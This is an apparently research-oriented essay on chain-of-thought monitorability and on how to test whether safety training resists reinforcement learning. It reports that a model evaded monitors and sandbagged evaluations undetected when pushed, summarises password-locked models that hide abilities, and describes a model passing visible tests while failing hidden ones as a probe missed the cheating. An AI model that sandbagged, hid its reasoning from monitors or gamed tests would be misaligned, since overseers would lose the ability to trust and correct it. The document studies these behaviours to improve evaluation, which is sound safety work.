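In its post about Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its reasoning traces out of the reward. OpenAI then disclosed that some of its graders had read them too, a mistake it found by building a system to detect such training and scanning its previous runs. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account, which Redwood saw in draft. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (the complete records of what the model wrote and did on a task).

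OpenAI had several reasons to think that little had changed. Graders that saw the trace agreed with graders that did not see it about as often as two graders without the trace agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. A score for monitorability, which measures how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour, stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

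OpenAI also ran experiments in which rewards depended on the trace. The properties it examined, such as how confident the traces sounded, did not change substantially. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model.

Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI, and says this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. But the checks could miss a narrow change. Suppose the policy mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowered the reward only for those. Those trajectories would make up 15 in a million of the total. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) The policy could learn to leave out such remarks without changing its overall monitorability score.

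The percentages are also small only relative to the training run, and a tiny share of a commercial run can exceed an entire academic experiment. The comparison between graders could not rule out that the trace changed 1% of the verdicts. If the whole run had ten trillion tokens, which Redwood offers only as a possibility, trajectories with a changed verdict would contain up to 1.5 billion tokens. At 5,000 tokens per response, that is 300,000 responses, about six times as many as Kim and colleagues needed to train TARS.

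To compare runs of different sizes, Redwood assumes that the effects of weak pressure add up linearly across trajectories. If the trace accounts for one ten-thousandth of the spread in rewards, then 10,000 trajectories should change the reasoning about as much as one trajectory whose reward depends entirely on the trace. This assumption is reasonable for a plain policy gradient with small steps. Under GRPO, which magnifies small differences in reward, it could underestimate the effect when the responses in a group are otherwise equally good.

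Redwood estimates that there is perhaps a 3% chance that the mistake suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying. Even then, it expects that the reasoning trace would usually reveal a harmful action when the model attempted one. The greater loss would be evidence of what the model was inclined to do before it had an opportunity to do it.

How convincing the account is depends on how much a reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood finds it very reasonable if the undisclosed details are favourable, but not at all convincing if OpenAI selected the evidence to reassure people. OpenAI added information to the post that answered Redwood's most important questions, but it considers the total amount of training, which matters a great deal here, commercially sensitive.

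### The fall in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has since reported a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model can control its reasoning trace better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. On certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

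There isn't enough evidence to attribute this to rewarding traces. OpenAI names no cause in the overview, and it changed several things between the two models, including the mix of pretraining data and the grading during reinforcement learning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that the design changed too. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass their internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work without writing it down. The safety experts in the article feared that other companies would copy this design and take it further, but they were not necessarily claiming that it had made Astra harder to monitor.

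Earlier research by the company makes reinforcement learning in general a less likely cause. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully, and that models tended to be easier to monitor when they thought for longer. Astra could still differ, because its training was newer and may have been larger. Separating the causes would require training versions of the model that differ in only one respect, and even one version is very expensive to train.

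OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside the company, Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. That is good news if the flags come from the model's actions. If the monitors rely partly on the trace, a less revealing trace could also lower the count:

| Invented case | Tasks with misbehaviour | Share that monitors catch | Flags |
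|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Newer model behaves better | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Newer model reveals less | 100 | 40% | 40 |

Some evidence favours the explanation that Astra behaves better. The evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid its monitors, so monitors may miss much less in ordinary use. Astra also broke security and safety restrictions less often in other alignment tests. The most reliable check would ignore the reasoning trace and look at what the model did, such as whether it deleted a file without permission. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought, and it says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it measures monitorability during training and before release.

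## What these experiments can show about the robustness of safety training

When a reward for unsafe reasoning fails to make it more common, people may draw any of three conclusions, which need very different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This run did not change the behaviour | Enough responses from before and after training, judged by something other than the reward |
| Reinforcement learning can hardly change the behaviour | The same result with many settings and random seeds, and a run with those settings that does spread another, equally rare behaviour |
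| Safety training protects the model | A version of the model without that training, and a measure of how much reinforcement learning it takes to change each version |

In Worden and Shin's arithmetic experiment, the share of flagged traces hardly changed. This supports the claim about the run, but only weakly, because their classifier was unreliable. They drew the broader conclusion that the model's reasoning is robust. The result is not good evidence that safety training made it robust, because the model had little or no safety training.

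### What training the distilled model had

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the training of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model in the arithmetic experiment. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B for two or three passes over about 805,000 samples, with no reinforcement learning. About three quarters of the samples are mathematics and code, and most of the rest are general tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation.

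The reasoning samples came from a version of R1 that had completed only its first stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI introduced its safety reward only in the second stage, so that reward did not influence the traces the distilled model learned from. Some of the general samples came from the fine-tuning data of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, and may include refusals, which could explain why the distilled model declines some harmful requests.

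The arithmetic study therefore tested a habit of working problems out, rather than safety training. The model had learned this habit from nearly 400,000 mathematics samples. The fine-tuning took roughly 25,000 to 38,000 updates with batches of 64, and its initial learning rate was 50 times Worden and Shin's. A short PPO run may have been too little training to undo the habit.

The 70-billion-parameter model in the same series started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Repeating the experiment on that model would show how a model with prior safety training responds, but any difference from the smaller model's results could also be due to the difference in size.

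### Comparing the effort needed to change two models

A fair test of safety training compares two copies of the same model, one given the safety training and the other given the same number of updates on harmless tasks. Comparing a base model with its chat version is less informative, because the chat version has also learned to follow instructions. The o3-mini experiment came close to a fair test, and the version without safety data became more misaligned.

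Further training may not make a model harder to corrupt. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of openly available models under attacks that modify a model's weights or internal representations. It found signs that the two versions differ in robustness, but in opposite directions for Llama-3 and Qwen3. Most of these attacks use supervised examples, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the starting rate of the behaviour matters more.

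The comparison also needs a unit of effort. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, measures effort by the number of fine-tuning steps and the cost of each, and estimates that 10,000 steps on a relatively small model cost about $200. For reinforcement learning, sampled responses are a better unit than steps because batch sizes vary so much.

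Safety training can make a behaviour harder to reinforce just by making it rare. Suppose it lowers the rate of shortcuts from 10% to 0.4%. In the single-logit model, the time needed to reach 50% then rises from about 13 units to 260. A warm start that brings the rate back to 10% removes all of this protection. Researchers could test whether safety training does anything more by using a warm start to bring copies with and without it to the same rate, then comparing how much reinforcement learning each still needs.

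### How many responses are enough

Suppose a researcher samples 500 responses after training and finds no shortcuts. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.6%. The result is therefore compatible with any rate up to about 0.6%, so the rate could even have risen slightly from 0.4%.

To detect a change from a rate *p*₁ to a rate *p*₂, the number of responses needed both before and after training is approximately

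$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here *z*_α/2 is 1.96 if the researcher accepts a 5% risk of seeing a change where none exists, and *z*_β is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Starting from 0.4%, the formula gives these numbers:

| Rate after training | Responses needed before and after |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | about 5,800 |
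| 2.5% | about 500 |
| 5% | about 190 |

With 500 responses each time, a doubling from 0.4% would mean about two shortcuts before training and four after it, a difference that often arises by chance. Large changes are much easier to detect. (The last row is only a rough guide, because 190 responses would contain less than one shortcut on average before training.)

The formula assumes that every label is correct. If the classifier is right 96% of the time on both kinds of trace, false alarms hide most of the difference, and detecting the same doubling takes about 50,000 responses each time. That estimate holds only if the false alarm rate stays constant while the policy's writing changes. Responses to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so sampling more prompts helps more than sampling each prompt more often.

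### How conclusions change with the training settings

A large sample gives a precise result for one trained model, but another training run might have ended differently. The best evidence for this comes from research on safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model so that later fine-tuning cannot easily restore it, and concluded that TAR was the first method to withstand the paper's tests. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) repeated three of the fine-tuning attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. A multiple-choice test, on which guessing scores 25%, measured the model's knowledge of biological weapons. In the original report, two of the attacks left the score near chance and the third raised it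 to about 45%. In the repeated runs, the highest score for each attack was above 60%, close to the score of the model without the safeguard.

Other small changes also made the attacks more effective. One of the original attacks raised the learning rate gradually over the first 30 steps and then kept it constant. When Qi and colleagues extended this phase to 100 steps and then lowered the rate gradually, the attack succeeded consistently. The training records suggest that, with the original settings, the first updates were so large that the loss (the error that training minimises) jumped. The safeguard may therefore have worked mainly by making fine-tuning unstable. Attacks were also more reliable with a standard Hugging Face training program than with the original code.

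Test scores also depended on how the question was formatted and how the answer was extracted. An earlier version of the safeguarded model scored near chance with the standard prompt, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the question in the model's usual chat format and extracted the answer from its full reply.

Hossain and colleagues searched for the most damaging settings, running 40 trials for each pair of model and attack. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model can look harmful after training has ruined its abilities. For each of the 21 models, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper also cites a review finding that developers of safeguards often claim resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result in independent tests was resistance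 to several hundred.

These studies tested deliberate safeguards against supervised attacks, so their figures don't apply to training that rewards shortcuts. But they show that a model can easily look robust when it is tested under only one set of settings. Qi and colleagues recommend limiting claims of robustness to the attacks tested, as ratings for burglary safes do. A safe rated TL-15 withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, and the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

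### The controls, one by one

A positive control shows that the training can change a model at all. *An ARENA 6.0 capstone model organism of encoded reasoning*, a project from a course in AI safety research, rewarded a model for text that a BERT classifier scored as toxic. The model soon stopped reasoning about mathematics problems and wrote toxic text, which confirmed that the code worked. However, this test used a smaller model with its reasoning turned off and its output limited to 100 tokens, so it did not show that the original settings would work.

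A reward for correct products would be a suitable control for arithmetic. In a thesis on multiplication, Tattersall used reinforcement learning to raise accuracy on three-digit problems from 30% to 94%. Part of the gain came from changes to the algorithm, such as dropping the KL penalty on prompts where all responses earned the same reward, so an unmodified run may improve less. Correct products are already common before training, so a researcher would need a second control that rewards a rare harmless phrase.

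The reward curve can show whether a run ended too early. In the toxicity experiment, the average reward began to rise only after a relatively long time, even though the task was easy. Stopping the run before then would have made the model seem resistant to the training. Measuring behaviour during training is useful for the same reason. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing safeguards, records it throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after.

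Experiments that use a warm start need a separate control for it. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored a model's ability to answer harmful questions, which a safeguard was supposed to have removed. If shortcuts spread after a warm start, the examples may have taught the model to take them, or the fine-tuning may have weakened its earlier training in general. Running a second warm start with the same number of careful traces would help to separate these effects.

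Several seeds are necessary because the unit that varies is the training run, not the response. If three runs out of three leave the behaviour unchanged, the true share of runs that would change it could still be as high as 63%. Comparing two conditions is also difficult with so few runs. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) points out that even three successes out of three against none out of three gives a *p*-value of 0.1. Four out of four against none out of four would give 0.03.

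A second classifier, not used in the reinforcement learning, should be trained on different data from the first, or it may make the same mistakes. For multiplication, a program that checks every written step is even better.

The classifier also needs to be checked in the way it is used during training. Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on programming tasks and penalised cheating with a probe of the model's internal activations. They had validated the probe at the end of the model's code, where it told cheating from honest responses moderately well. During training, their program instead read the probe after a short added exchange about whether the response was truthful. There the score was about a billionth from the first recorded step onward, so the penalty had almost no effect. In each of the three runs, at least 95% of the final programs passed the visible test but failed a hidden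 one, while the probe's scores indicated no cheating.

To avoid this mistake, a researcher could run a hundred labelled traces through the training program itself and check that the unsafe ones receive higher rewards. This would also reveal a reversed reward sign or a classifier that reads only the beginning of each trace.

Human readers can then find what the scores miss, but they should not know which traces came from the trained model. Zhou and Tao read 90 programs that had failed the visible test, from the three runs in which cheating remained less common, and judged 88 of them to be real attempts with mistakes. This is good evidence that the model had not stopped trying. But human reading is a poor way to estimate the rate of a rare behaviour, since finding no shortcuts in 100 traces cannot rule out a rate of 3%.

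### Models with a behaviour hidden on purpose

When reinforcement learning fails to bring out a behaviour, the researcher usually cannot tell whether the model was capable of it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) removed this uncertainty by fine-tuning models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. They knew the models had the ability, so they could attribute any failure to the method they used to recover it.

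With supervised fine-tuning, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. A multiple-choice test required a few hundred demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning was less reliable. In one version, which ran for up to 50 rounds, the model wrote 640 answers per round and Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned it on 64 of the best. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming, where the weak model sometimes succeeded, but did worse in mathematics, where the weak model was very poor. When the locked model produced random tokens without the password, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. The researchers also tried PPO, the method used in the arithmetic experiment, but had difficulty getting it to work.

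Someone who tried only reinforcement learning on the mathematics model might have concluded that it resisted change, but a few demonstrations would have unlocked it. The claim that reinforcement learning can hardly produce a behaviour is therefore much weaker than the claim that no training can easily produce it.

The same technique could calibrate a test of shortcut reasoning. A researcher could train a model to guess when the prompt contains a password and otherwise to calculate carefully, guessing in only about 0.4% of responses. If a classifier reward could not make this model guess often without the password, the same reward's failure on an ordinary model would be weak evidence that the ordinary model resists learning to guess.

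Greenblatt and colleagues also made the kind of comparison that a claim about safety training requires, between 18-million-parameter models locked from the beginning of training and others locked later by fine-tuning. The models locked from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Models with the same visible behaviour can therefore differ in how easily training changes it, although results from such small models on a toy task may not hold for larger ones.

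Password-locked models are a limited test of the robustness of safety training. The weak model had learned from the strong model's answers, so the samples included some good answers for reinforcement learning to reward. A behaviour hidden for other reasons might never appear in the samples. Password-locking also hides an ability, whereas safety training usually tries to suppress a tendency.

### A decisive version of the arithmetic experiment

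An experiment that could separate the three claims would go as follows:

1. Make two copies of one reasoning model. Train one to show complete working and admit uncertainty, and train the other for as many updates on neutral tasks. Training in refusals alone might have no effect on multiplication.
2. Use three-digit problems. There are 810,000 of them, compared with 8,100 two-digit ones, so it is easy to keep training and test problems apart, and the model is less likely to know the answers by heart.
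3. Train the classifier on shortcuts that reach correct answers and careful calculations with slips, then test it inside the training program.
4. Reward a harmless phrase that starts out as rare as the shortcuts, and search for settings that make it common in both copies.
5. Use these settings to reward shortcuts, and search further if nothing happens. As a negative control, run the same training with the classifier's scores shuffled among the responses to each prompt. This shows how much the model changes when the reward carries no information.
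6. Continue for several times as many responses as the phrase needed, and check the written steps with a program throughout. Sample at least 5,800 responses before and after.
7. Repeat the runs that reward shortcuts after a warm start that brings both copies to a rate of 5%.

Two copies, three rewards (shortcuts, the phrase and the shuffled scores) and four seeds make 24 runs, not counting the search for settings or the warm starts. Zhou and Tao needed about 200 hours on A100 GPUs for ten runs of 120 steps with an 8-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 24 runs of the same length would take about 480 hours, and longer runs would take proportionally more. This exceeds the budget of a course project but is well within that of a research group.

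The main results would have these meanings:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The harmless phrase stays rare | The training is too weak to test either copy |
| The classifier's score rises, but the working stays complete | The policy has exploited the classifier, which needs repair before another run |
| The phrase spreads, but shortcuts stay rare in both copies | Careful arithmetic is hard to train away, and the added safety training is not needed to explain it |
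| Shortcuts spread equally fast in both copies | The safety training gave no measurable protection |
| Shortcuts spread more slowly in the safety-trained copy | The safety training protected the model |
| Shortcuts spread faster in the safety-trained copy | The safety training made the model easier to change |

If the safety-trained copy changes more slowly, the warm-started runs can help explain why. If both copies change at the same speed in those runs, safety training protected the model by making shortcuts rare. If the safety-trained copy still changes more slowly, its training also made shortcuts harder to reinforce.

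If shortcuts stay rare in both copies, the experiment cannot show whether safety training adds anything, because neither copy has reached the point where a difference would appear. The researchers would then have to train for longer or rely on the warm-started runs.

Any finding that safety training protected a model should state the limits of the test. The researchers could report, for example, that the safety-trained copy withstood 200,000 rewarded responses at every learning rate up to 10⁻⁵. They would still need to test supervised fine-tuning separately, since fine-tuning on a single demonstration was sometimes enough to unlock a password-locked model.
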